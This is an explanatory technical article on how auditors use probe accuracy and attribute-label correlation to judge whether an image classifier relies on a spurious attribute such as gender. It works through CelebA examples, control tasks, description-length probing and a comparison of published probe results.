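# Inferring a model's reliance on a spurious feature from probe accuracy and attribute–label correlation

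## What a probe score and a correlation are supposed to show

A neural network can reach high accuracy by using an attribute that merely tends to accompany the right answer. This is a concern when the attribute is a person's gender, age or race. Auditors commonly check for it by measuring how strongly the attribute correlates with the label in the training data and how accurately a small classifier, called a probe, can predict the attribute from the network's internal representation of its inputs. If both are high, they suspect that the network relies on the attribute.

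### The blond-hair classifier

The usual example comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell whether a person has blond hair. Their training set holds 162,770 pictures, and only 1,387 of them show blond men. Gender is a spurious feature for this task because it is correlated with the label in the training data but need not be where the model is applied. It is also a sensitive attribute, a property on which a decision should not improperly depend. Misjudging hair colour does little harm, but a sensitive attribute can also be a spurious feature in hiring or lending.

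Such a network has a backbone, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called the embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a prediction. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) describes a version whose backbone is a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The head is a single linear layer that computes one weighted sum of those numbers for "blond" and another for "not blond". The network predicts the label with the larger sum.

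Average accuracy doesn't show how well a network classifies rare pictures. Sagawa and colleagues divided pictures into four groups by hair colour and gender, and reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the network did worst. Their ordinarily trained network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group on new pictures. On the training pictures it had scored 99.9% even in its worst group, so it had fitted the rare ones but failed to generalise to new ones.

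Reliance on gender would produce a gap like that. Here, a model relies on, or uses, an attribute if its predictions change when only that attribute changes. Worst-group accuracy does not isolate gender in this way, since it compares different people in different photographs. A network might also do badly on blond men because 1,387 examples are too few to learn how their hair varies. This ambiguity is one reason to look inside the network as well.

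### From two numbers to a suspicion

To build a probe for gender, an auditor freezes the backbone, computes embeddings for pictures with known gender annotations, and trains a small classifier to predict gender from the embeddings alone. The auditor then scores the probe on held-out pictures. If the probe does well, the embedding encodes gender. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) did this in *BiasFlow* with a smaller ResNet trained on the blond-hair task, and a linear probe recovered gender 93.2% of the time.

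The claim that a model's embeddings encode a feature is meaningful only relative to a stated kind of probe. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several models that embed X-rays and text together. Probes predicted the patient's sex and age better than chance from every model's embeddings, but the results for race depended on the probe. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by the cases closest to it, did little better than guessing for almost all the models. A linear probe failed for some of them, while a small neural network still recovered race.

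With both measurements in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The attribute goes with the label, so using it would pay. In CelebA, the crude rule "no man is blond" misclassifies 1,387 training pictures, less than 1% of the whole set.
2. The embedding contains the attribute, so the model could use it. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the same numbers that the head takes a weighted sum of, and training could have given the head the probe's weights.
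3. Therefore the model probably does use it.

Only the third step is in dispute. It is somewhat plausible, because training favours whatever lowers the error, and gender is easily readable from the network's embedding even though the network was not trained to predict it. But "probably" implies that most networks with high values on both measurements rely on the attribute, and neither measurement establishes that. Deng and colleagues reject the step outright for their own probes, writing that a new probe's ability to find an attribute does not show that the original classifier uses it.

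### One attribute or many

The check has two forms, which support different conclusions. In the simpler form, the auditor considers both the probe accuracy for a single attribute and that attribute's correlation with the task label. For the blond-hair network, these are the gender probe's accuracy and the correlation between being male and being blond.

The other form compares many attributes. The auditor trains a separate probe for each and plots its accuracy against that attribute's correlation with a sensitive attribute such as gender. Deng and colleagues did this for twelve CelebA annotations, including "narrow eyes", which has almost no correlation with being male, and "wearing lipstick", which has one of the strongest. They had added a training penalty to weaken the network's encoding of gender, and only wanted to know whether it also damaged the encoding of attributes that have little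 to do with gender. Someone auditing an ordinary network might go further and take accuracy that rises with correlation as a sign that the embedding is organised around gender and that the model relies on it.

That reading is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the task label. The correlation between lipstick and gender doesn't show whether gender helps to predict hair colour, so the many-attribute form doesn't support the first step of the argument unless the auditor separately measures the correlation between gender and hair colour. A high probe score for lipstick is also ambiguous, because the probe may be detecting lipstick itself or detecting gender and guessing lipstick from that.

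### Correlated, encoded, used, at fault

Discussions of probe results often conflate four questions: whether the attribute is correlated with the label, whether the embedding encodes it, whether the model uses it, and whether any such use is a fault.

Correlation is a property of the data. An auditor can calculate it from the annotations before any network is trained, and it is the same for every network trained on the same pictures. Encoding is a property of the backbone. To measure it, the auditor needs embeddings, attribute annotations and a probe, but neither the task label nor the head. Use depends on the whole model. To establish it, the auditor has to change the attribute, or the part of the embedding that carries it, and check how the predictions respond.

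The word "spurious" can refer to a correlation in the data or to a model's use of a feature. Sagawa and colleagues define spurious correlations as misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold, which is mainly a claim about data. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, a benchmark of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, call a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class, so their definition already implies use. Two people can therefore agree that gender is a spurious feature of the blond-hair task when one means that gender correlates with hair color in the photographs and the other means that the network uses gender to predict hair color.

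Whether a model's use of a feature is a fault depends on what the model is for, so measuring the network alone cannot settle the question. Lynch and colleagues point out that people use context too, and that spurious features are not always harmful. They call a feature harmful only if it can trigger a class prediction by itself, when the object is absent from the picture. It may be sensible for a chest X-ray model to use a patient's age, since age is a risk factor for many diseases.

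Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation objectionable. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) examined the reasons given in 287 papers. The most common, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not carry over to new data. Others were that the feature was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that relying on it would do harm (80), and that a person would not use it (53). A paper could count under more than one reason. Only 12 papers fell under a causal definition, although in statistics a spurious correlation is one that is not causal.

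These complaints don't always apply together. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that responded to a metal token which radiology technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Every complaint applies to that feature. Gender in a hiring model, however, might keep predicting past hiring decisions quite reliably in new data and still be something the employer must not use. An auditor who reports a spurious feature should therefore say which complaint applies.

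### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to monitor image networks layer by layer. They compared the probes to thermometers and kept them separate from the model so that measuring it could not alter it. They mostly probed for the classes the network was already learning, but noted that any other set of labels would work. Their general question was whether a given part of the model encodes any information about a given factor. Probing then spread to language research, where investigators used it to look for grammatical and other linguistic properties. By the time Belinkov (2021) surveyed the field in *Probing Classifiers*, several studies had documented probing's limitations.

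*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) did much to turn attention to demographic attributes in text models. Elazar and Goldberg worried that systems for credit, insurance or hiring might pick up applicants' race or gender from their writing. They trained networks on Twitter messages for innocuous tasks, such as classifying sentiment as positive or negative, then froze each network's encoder (its backbone) and trained an "attacker", in effect a probe, on the encoder's output. In their terms, an attribute has "leaked" if the attacker beats chance, and it is "guarded" if no attacker can be trained to do so.

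In their first experiment, the data were balanced so that race was uncorrelated with sentiment and guessing would score 50%. The attacker predicted the writer's race correctly 64.5% of the time, measured against labels inferred from wording and location. A network trained directly to predict race reached 83.9%. They then skewed the data so that race correlated with sentiment, while still training and testing the attacker on balanced examples, and its accuracy rose to 73.5%. Correlation with the label seems to have strengthened the encoding. But when the task was to predict whether a message mentions another user, the attacker's accuracy on age rose only from 59.4% to 59.7%.

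Elazar and Goldberg soundly reason that a prediction cannot depend on race if the representation carries no information about race. In their abstract, they also argue the converse, concluding from the leakage that the classifiers' decisions "likely condition on" demographic attributes. This is the disputed third step, and the balanced experiment is an awkward basis for it, because race was readable from the representation there even though it did not help predict the label.

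### The strong reading in current use

Hai and Li (2026) write in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that linear probes are the standard instrument for detecting social bias in language models' representations, and that they underpin bias benchmarks and model cards, the documents developers publish to describe a model. They imagine an auditor who must certify that a model does not encode gender stereotypes. On matched sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", her probe scores a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. On realistic text, most of which never mentions gender, the same method applied to the same model scores 0.70. The auditor therefore has to question whether the score properly measures what the model encodes, even before considering whether the model uses it.

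Some researchers call a representation biased because it encodes a demographic attribute. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) probed the layers of three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, for 126 combinations of race, age and gender. It states that high accuracy "would indicate that the representation is biased". But the networks don't predict any of those demographic labels, and the study didn't compare the probe scores with any decisions about people. "Biased" here can only mean that a probe can distinguish the groups using the layer's activations. Whether a network uses that information, and whether using it leads to unfair treatment, are separate questions.

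The rule is most explicit in ShortKit-ML, an open-source toolkit for finding shortcuts in embeddings. Its intended users include healthcare teams that validate medical imaging models, and its published data include 10,000 CelebA embeddings with gender labels. The flowchart in ShortKit-ML's *Probe-based Detection* runs from embeddings to a probe to an accuracy score, and high accuracy leads to a box marked "Shortcut Detected". The sample code prints a high-risk warning for any accuracy above 0.7. The toolkit's home page defines shortcuts as spurious correlations between input features and labels that fail to generalise, but the probe takes in only embeddings and group labels. Without the task label or the model's head, it can't test the correlation in that definition or whether the model uses it.

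The cut-offs are also loose. A probe accuracy of 75% counts as high risk on the page about probes but medium risk in ShortKit-ML's *Detection Methods Overview*. If 80% of the people in a dataset belong to one group, a probe that always guesses that group scores 80%, which falls in the "high" band although the probe has learned nothing. The documentation advises against probing highly imbalanced groups. It also offers a correction that subtracts this base rate and rescales the remainder, which would reduce the score to zero, but its risk bands use uncorrected accuracy.

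ShortKit-ML's developers recommend running several methods together because no single one detects every type of shortcut. This guards against missing a shortcut but does little to prevent false alarms. By default, the toolkit reports high risk when it counts two or more warning signs, and its introductory example combines the probe, a clustering method, statistical tests for differences between groups, and a search for directions in the embedding that separate them. All four examine whether the embedding distinguishes the groups, so their agreement strengthens the case that the embedding encodes the attribute but adds almost no evidence that the model uses it. The toolkit also has methods that bear more directly on predictions, including a comparison of error rates across groups and an estimate of an attribute's causal effect, but an auditor has to choose them.

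## Measuring the correlation and the probe's accuracy

The correlation between attribute and label is easy to calculate, but the probe's accuracy takes more care to measure because it depends partly on that correlation, on how common the attribute is, and on how powerful a probe the auditor chooses.

### The two-by-two table

When the label and the attribute are both binary, the counts of their four combinations fully describe how the two are associated in a dataset. *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a method for training networks to perform well in every group, reports these counts for the CelebA training images.

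| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

Blond hair is about twelve times as common among the women (24.2%) as among the men (2.0%). The phi coefficient puts this into one number. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two variables that can each take only the values 0 and 1. If a is the number of blond men, b of blond women, c of non-blond men and d of non-blond women, then

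φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For these counts, ad is about 99 million, bc about 1,530 million and the denominator about 4,657 million, so φ is about −0.31. The sign is negative because men are blond less often than women. It would be positive if the auditor coded women as 1 and men as 0, so only the size matters here. For an attribute with more than two values, such as race, a related measure, Cramér's V, runs from 0 to 1.

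The correlation's magnitude of 0.31 is close to the limit for a negative correlation in these data, because phi has a narrower range when one of the variables is rare. Phi could reach −1 only if every woman were blond and no man were. Since 14.9% of the people are blond and 58.1% are women, the lowest possible value is −0.36, which would require that no men were blond. Ranking several attributes by phi can therefore mislead an auditor, because rare attributes tend to have small values however closely they follow the label.

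The figures also differ between parts of the dataset. On the official test pictures, the counts in *ExMap* give a phi of −0.26, and the share of women rises to 61.4%. It makes sense to calculate the correlation on the training pictures, since the network learned from those, and the base rate on the pictures the auditor uses to score the probe.

### What a probe can get from the label alone

The network that classifies blond hair has to encode hair colour, and a gender probe can use that information. So the auditor needs to know how accurately the probe could predict gender from hair colour alone.

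Suppose someone has to guess each person's gender knowing only whether the picture is annotated "blond". Women make up 94.3% of the blond people and 51.7% of the others, so the best guess is "woman" either way. That guess is right 58.1% of the time, which is the base rate.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among women and the accuracy among men. Always guessing "woman" has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The rule "blond means woman, anything else means man" gets 24.2% of the women and 98.0% of the men right, so its balanced accuracy is 61.1%. Its plain accuracy is only 55.1%, which is below the base rate. Hair colour therefore carries some information about gender that plain accuracy doesn't show.

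Stronger correlations give the probe much more. In the simplest case, half the examples have the label, half have the attribute, and the two disagree equally often in both classes. Let p be the share of examples in which they agree. The cells of the table are then p/2, (1 − p)/2, (1 − p)/2 and p/2, each row and column adds up to 1/2, and the formula for phi reduces to

φ = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

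Now suppose that the embedding contains the label and nothing else. The best a probe can do is read the label and report it as the attribute, or report the opposite if the correlation is negative. Its accuracy is therefore

(1 + |φ|) / 2

That comes to 65% when phi is 0.3, 75% when it is 0.5, and 90% when it is 0.8.

The probe score partly depends on the correlation, so the two together are weaker evidence of reliance than they would be if they were independent. If the attribute correlates strongly with the label and the network has learned the label well, the probe will score well whatever the backbone does with the attribute itself. In the balanced case, if a network encoded its own task perfectly and nothing else, probe accuracy would cross ShortKit-ML's 0.7 threshold for a high-risk warning as soon as phi passed 0.4.

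The formula is only approximate for real data. It gives 65% for CelebA, where the true label-only figure is 61.1%, because the classes are uneven. For balanced accuracy, an exact version replaces |φ| with the difference between the share of women who are blond and the share of men who are, which is 22.2 percentage points here. The network's errors also matter. If the embedding contains the right label with probability q, and the errors are independent of the attribute, |φ| is multiplied by 2q − 1. With a phi of 0.8 and a network that is right 95% of the time, the floor falls from 90% to 86%.

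The floor can also be higher than the formula gives. An embedding usually contains a graded score for how blond the hair looks, and if women's hair tends to be lighter even among people not annotated as blond, the score contains more information about gender than the annotation does. The auditor can check this by training a gender classifier on the head's output alone, which shows how accurately gender can be predicted from the hair-colour prediction.

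Deng and colleagues' gender probe scored 93.2%, which annotated hair colour alone couldn't have produced. Their network's embedding therefore contained other information about gender, or about things correlated with it.

### Holding the label fixed

One remedy is to train and score the probe within a single class. Among non-blond people the label is constant, so the probe can't use it to tell men from women. This class is large, with 138,503 training pictures, and nearly balanced between men and women, with a base rate of 51.7%.

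The blond class is harder to use because a probe that always predicts "woman" is right 94.3% of the time there, and the official test set has only 180 blond men. If a probe classifies 90% of those men correctly, sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction.

The other remedy is to build a dataset in which label and attribute are independent, as Elazar and Goldberg did for race and sentiment. With CelebA, the auditor can draw 1,387 training pictures from each of the four groups, for a total of 5,548, or 3.4% of the training set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes subsampling the CelebA groups in a similar way, but to control the correlation in the network's own training data. The probe's training data must be balanced as well as its test data. Otherwise the probe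 may learn to rely on hair colour and then score too low on the balanced test set, where hair colour doesn't help.

Holding the label fixed doesn't always change the result. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed language models for superficial cues, such as whether one sentence contains only words from another. They mixed examples with different task labels, and report that the trends did not differ when they split the examples by label. But an auditor can only find out whether the split matters by trying it, and the formula above shows that the effect can be large when phi is high.

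### Running the probe

Auditors usually probe the layer just before the head, because the head receives only that layer's output. Probing earlier layers can show where in the network the attribute appears or fades. High accuracy there is weaker evidence that the prediction relies on the attribute, because later layers may discard what the probe found.

A linear probe is the natural first choice for a network with a linear head because it has the same limits as the head. A non-linear probe can find information that such a head could not read directly, which matters more when the concern is privacy. Sometimes the choice of probe makes little difference. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tried to predict up to 113 attributes from the embeddings of two face-recognition systems, using neural networks of various depths and widths. In most cases, accuracy for a given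 attribute varied by only one or two percentage points between designs.

Terhörst and colleagues give three possible reasons for a probe's failure: the embedding has no pattern for the attribute, the pattern is too complex for the probe, or the data are too few or too unrepresentative to reveal it. They therefore draw conclusions only about what the embeddings contain, not about what is missing from them.

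The probe needs separate data for training, tuning and final scoring. CelebA has more than 200,000 pictures of about 10,000 people, so a random split would put pictures of the same person in more than one part, and the probe could then predict gender from features that identify people in its training data. Terhörst and colleagues avoided this by putting all of each person's pictures in either the training part or the test part. Pictures that the backbone was not trained on are also safer, because a network that fits its training pictures as closely as Sagawa and colleagues' did may embed them differently from new ones.

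A probe's plain accuracy depends on the base rate. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, and so does the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Both are 50% for a probe that has learned nothing. Unlike balanced accuracy, the AUROC also doesn't depend on where the auditor sets the cut-off between the two answers.

The annotations also limit the score. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, CelebA's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. If 3% of the gender labels were wrong at random, a probe that always identified gender correctly would score only 97%. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, add that the "male" label records how someone classified a person's appearance, and that the documentation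 says little about who did this or how they handled unclear cases. A "gender" probe on CelebA therefore predicts how someone judged a person's appearance.

The auditor should then run the same probe on two other networks. A network with random weights shows how much a probe can get from the input and the architecture alone, and a pretrained network shows what the probe could already detect before training on the task. Mendelson and Belinkov used both baselines with the language model BERT. They trained linear probes to tell whether all the words of one sentence appear in another, on data where guessing would score 50%. The probes scored 59.7% on the random network, 77.4% on the pretrained model and 88.8% on the model after training on the task. Training on the task therefore accounts for about 11 of the 39 points above chance.

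Finally, the auditor should repeat the measurement with different random seeds. The probe's starting weights affect the result a little, but the seeds used to train the network can affect it more. Mendelson and Belinkov trained every model five times. For a closely related cue, whether one sentence is a subsequence of the other, the probe's accuracy on the task-trained model was 91.3% with a spread of 3.6 points, which is enough to hide many of the differences an auditor might report.

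### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may succeed because of its own capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an embedding preserves everything about its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Alain and Bengio compare a probe to a thermometer, but Hewitt and Liang suggest comparing it to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

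Hewitt and Liang's experiments used ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. The probes had to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. Hewitt and Liang also built a control task in which they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

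| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large non-linear probe could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the embedding. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy, and so did using fewer training examples. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help, although it was the most popular way to constrain probes.

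A trained and an untrained network also differed much more in selectivity than in accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version with an untrained network in place of the layers that process context. Its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained version relied far more on recognising individual words.

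Other researchers accept the need for a baseline but object to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its new probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that representations cannot encode random labels, so any success must come from the probe. That assumption is shaky because the random tags depend on word identity, which embeddings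 do encode.

For faces, the equivalent of giving each word a fixed random tag is giving each person a fixed random gender. If the auditor instead gave each picture a random gender, no probe could beat chance on new pictures, and the test would be uninformative. With a fixed gender per person, a probe can succeed on new pictures of people it saw in training by recognising them. The auditor therefore has to let the same people appear in the training and test data for this control, contrary to the advice for the real probe.

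Another design handles the problem of correlation better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves their correlation with position and breaks all others. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were using more than position.

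For the blond-hair network, the auditor would shuffle the gender annotations among the blond people, and separately among the non-blond people. This leaves phi unchanged but removes any other connection between a picture and its gender annotation. A probe trained on the shuffled annotations can predict them only from hair colour, so its score on held-out pictures measures the label-only floor for that embedding and that probe. This method doesn't assume that the classes are balanced or the errors symmetric. The difference between this floor and the score of the probe trained on the original annotations shows how much that probe detects beyond the label.

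### Measuring code length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose evaluating probes by counting bits instead of errors. In their example, Alice has embeddings and their labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the embeddings, a short message is enough. The minimum description length (MDL) is the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels, and a probe gives an estimate of it.

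Without a probe, sending n labels with K possible values costs

L(uniform) = n log₂ K

which is one bit per picture for a yes-or-no attribute. The easier of their two methods to run, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes at the uniform price. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. They retrain on the larger set and continue until Bob has everything. If t is the size of the first block, the total is

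L(online) = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the later labels. The blocks in the paper grow from 0.1% of the data, roughly doubling each time. Mendelson and Belinkov turn the result into a ratio that they call compression:

C = L(uniform) / L(online)

A higher value means that the attribute is more extractable, that is, easier for a probe to recover.

An invented example shows what this adds to accuracy. Suppose 1,000 pictures, half of them of men, are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600, and the probe gives the correct gender a probability of 0.7 in the second block, 0.85 in the third and 0.95 in the last. The blocks take 100, 51.5, 46.9 and 44.4 bits, about 243 in total, so the compression is 4.1. For another attribute, the probabilities in the last three blocks might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95. The total is then about 392 bits and the compression 2.6. The final probes are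 equally good, but the second attribute took more data to learn.

Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's tags. With the embeddings from ELMo's first layer, a standard probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. Under their other method, the variational code, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. The online code gave similar lengths, 96 and 515 kilobits. The probe had to be far larger, or train on far more examples, to reach a similar accuracy on the random tags.

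At the layer below, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its context, accuracy was misleading. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), even though the random tags took 267 kilobits to encode and the real ones took 163. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten versions of the probe, but their code length was never shorter. Code length also varied less across random seeds. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second with one seed and lower accuracy with another, while the two layers' code lengths remained clearly different.

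Base rates can distort compression just as they distort accuracy. In CelebA, 94.3% of blond people are women, so a code that ignores the pictures and uses only this base rate needs about 0.32 bits per person. Compared with the one bit a uniform code needs, that is already a compression of about 3.2. Mendelson and Belinkov report the same value for word overlap in their task-trained model, but they had balanced their data first, so their value reflected something in the embeddings. For an unbalanced attribute, the auditor should balance the data too or compare the result with the code that uses only the base rate.

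Code length is also relevant to which features a network will learn to use, but it describes only the embedding and the labels. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, notes that control tasks address one confound, a probe's capacity to memorise, and code length addresses another, the effort the probe needs. Neither method shows whether the probe detects the attribute or something that accompanies it.

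### When the probe reads a correlate

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) show in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* that many features of photographs can correlate with gender. They trained classifiers to predict the annotated gender of people in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, after removing various parts of the pictures. A score of 50% would mean the classifier could not tell the two groups apart.

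| What the classifier received | AUROC on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The background, with the person's exact shape covered | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette on a plain background | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

Even a model given only three numbers for an image's average colour predicts gender better than chance, probably because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields while many pictures of women are close-ups. Meister and colleagues conclude that a gender prediction from such a model is close to incoherent. The model may instead be picking out, for example, the kind of person most likely to be holding an umbrella.

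These classifiers were trained on images, so the results show which gender cues a dataset contains, but not which of them a particular embedding preserves. A gender probe can use any cue that the embedding does preserve. Even an untrained network may well preserve average colour, which is another reason to run that baseline.

CelebA's pictures centre on faces, so backgrounds probably matter less there and grooming more. Park and He found a correlation of −0.789 between the "wearing lipstick" and "male" annotations, and −0.667 between "heavy makeup" and "male". If the lipstick and gender annotations were each evenly split, an embedding that encoded only whether someone wore lipstick would let a gender probe reach about 89% accuracy, not far below the 93.2% Deng and colleagues found.

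Hair colour also correlates with other features in CelebA. According to counts in *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024), a paper on reducing the effect of spurious correlations, 46% of blond people in the dataset have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others. More than 8% of the non-blond people are bald or wear a hat, and almost none of the blond people do. Short hair also seemed to go with non-blond hair, but this was judged by eye because CelebA has no annotation for length. A network might pick up any of these features while learning about hair colour. Several of them differ between men and women, so a gender probe could succeed even if the network hadn't encoded gender itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but high selectivity would not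 rule this out, because a probe that relies on lipstick would also beat a control task with random labels.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this by reversing the ordinary probe, which predicts one attribute from the embedding. Their encoding probe predicts the embedding from many attributes at once, using a linear regression that penalises large weights. They measure the unexplained variance, which is the share of the variation in the embeddings that the regression doesn't predict. Then they leave out one set of attributes, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. If gender adds nothing once lipstick and makeup are in the regression, leaving it out will not increase the unexplained variance, however well an ordinary probe can predict gender.

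They tested this on models of speech and text. In one speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet leaving out the speech sounds damaged the reconstruction more than leaving out the speaker's identity. The contrast was even sharper in the upper layers of a version trained further to identify speakers. There, removing speaker identity left almost all the variance unexplained, while removing speech sounds barely mattered, although an ordinary probe could still recover the sounds with better-than-baseline accuracy. The method can also show that a feature is more than a correlate. Grammatical features improved the reconstruction even when the regression already had information about the words.

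An auditor could apply the same method to the blond-hair network by predicting its 2,048 numbers from all of CelebA's annotations, with and without "male". The result would still depend on which attributes are annotated. Without an annotation for hair length, the regression would attribute the variation that length explains to "male". Shen and colleagues also warn that a set of features can look more important because it is larger or richer, that a linear regression can miss non-linear relationships, and that the method measures associations without intervening on the model. The share of variance also doesn't measure how much the model uses a feature, because a feature that explains very little of the variation in the embedding can still decide the prediction if the head gives a large weight to the direction that carries it.

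## A worked comparison on celebrity face images

Deng and colleagues published enough numbers to apply both forms of the check to the blond-hair task. They trained a small ResNet on CelebA pictures with ordinary training and with five methods meant to raise accuracy in the worst-performing group. They trained each version with and without a penalty for encoding gender, using three random seeds. Then they froze the backbones and trained linear probes on them to predict twelve CelebA attributes.

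### The penalty and the twelve probes

The penalty, BiasFlow Regularization (BFR), takes the average embedding of the men and the average embedding of the women within each hair-colour class and adds the squared distance between them to the training loss. Training therefore pulls the two averages together while the network is still learning to classify hair. In symbols, the added term is

L = (1/C) Σ ‖μ(c, men) − μ(c, women)‖² / d

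where μ is an average embedding, C is the number of classes, d is the length of the embedding, and the sum runs over the classes c. For most of the training methods, Deng and colleagues multiplied this term by 20 before adding it to the ordinary loss. Since BFR aligns only averages, a probe may still find gender in other differences, such as how widely the two groups spread around their shared centre.

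Deng and colleagues reasoned that if BFR is well targeted, probes for attributes unrelated to gender should keep their accuracy, and probes for closely related attributes should lose it. The table shows their results for ordinary training. The base rates come from the test-set counts in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for editing image embeddings.

| Attribute | Size of correlation with "male" | Base rate | Probe accuracy without BFR | Probe accuracy with BFR | Change |
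|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow eyes | 0.013 | 85.1% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0.0 |
| Blurry | 0.026 | 94.9% | 95.5% | 95.1% | −0.4 |
| Straight hair | 0.063 | 79.0% | 81.2% | 79.7% | −1.5 |
| Pale skin | 0.076 | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | −0.2 |
| Mouth open | 0.100 | 50.5% | 74.7% | 75.4% | +0.7 |
| Brown hair | 0.109 | 82.0% | 85.7% | 85.1% | −0.7 |
| Black hair | 0.111 | 72.8% | 85.5% | 82.8% | −2.8 |
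| Attractive | 0.302 | 50.4% | 78.1% | 72.6% | −5.6 |
| Young | 0.440 | 75.7% | 83.9% | 81.2% | −2.7 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.681 | 59.5% | 86.5% | 76.7% | −9.8 |
| Wearing lipstick | 0.789 | 52.2% | 89.2% | 76.6% | −12.5 |
| Male | 1.000 | 61.4% | 93.2% | 80.0% | −13.2 |

Some changes differ by 0.1 from the gap between the printed accuracies because of rounding.

The correlation printed for "young" looks wrong. According to *SwordBench*, 77.9% of the people in the training pictures are labelled young, but only 63.3% of the men are. That gives a correlation of about 0.30 in absolute value, not 0.440. Deng and colleagues may have swapped the values for "young" and "attractive", since 0.302 is printed for "attractive". The swap would affect only the order of two adjacent entries in the table, so it makes little difference to the rankings below.

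### Scores that match the base rate

The probe for narrow eyes scores 85.3%, but 85.1% of the people in the test set don't have narrow eyes, so the probe beats constant guessing by only 0.2 points. The probe for pale skin also gains 0.2 points, and the probe for blurry pictures gains about half a point.

Probe accuracy is even closer to the base rate for a backbone trained with BFR and Learning from Failure (LfF), a method that trains one network to exaggerate the bias and another to concentrate on the pictures the biased one gets wrong. The probes scored 85.1% for narrow eyes, 94.9% for blurry pictures, 79.0% for straight hair and 95.8% for pale skin, each equal to the attribute's base rate to one decimal place.

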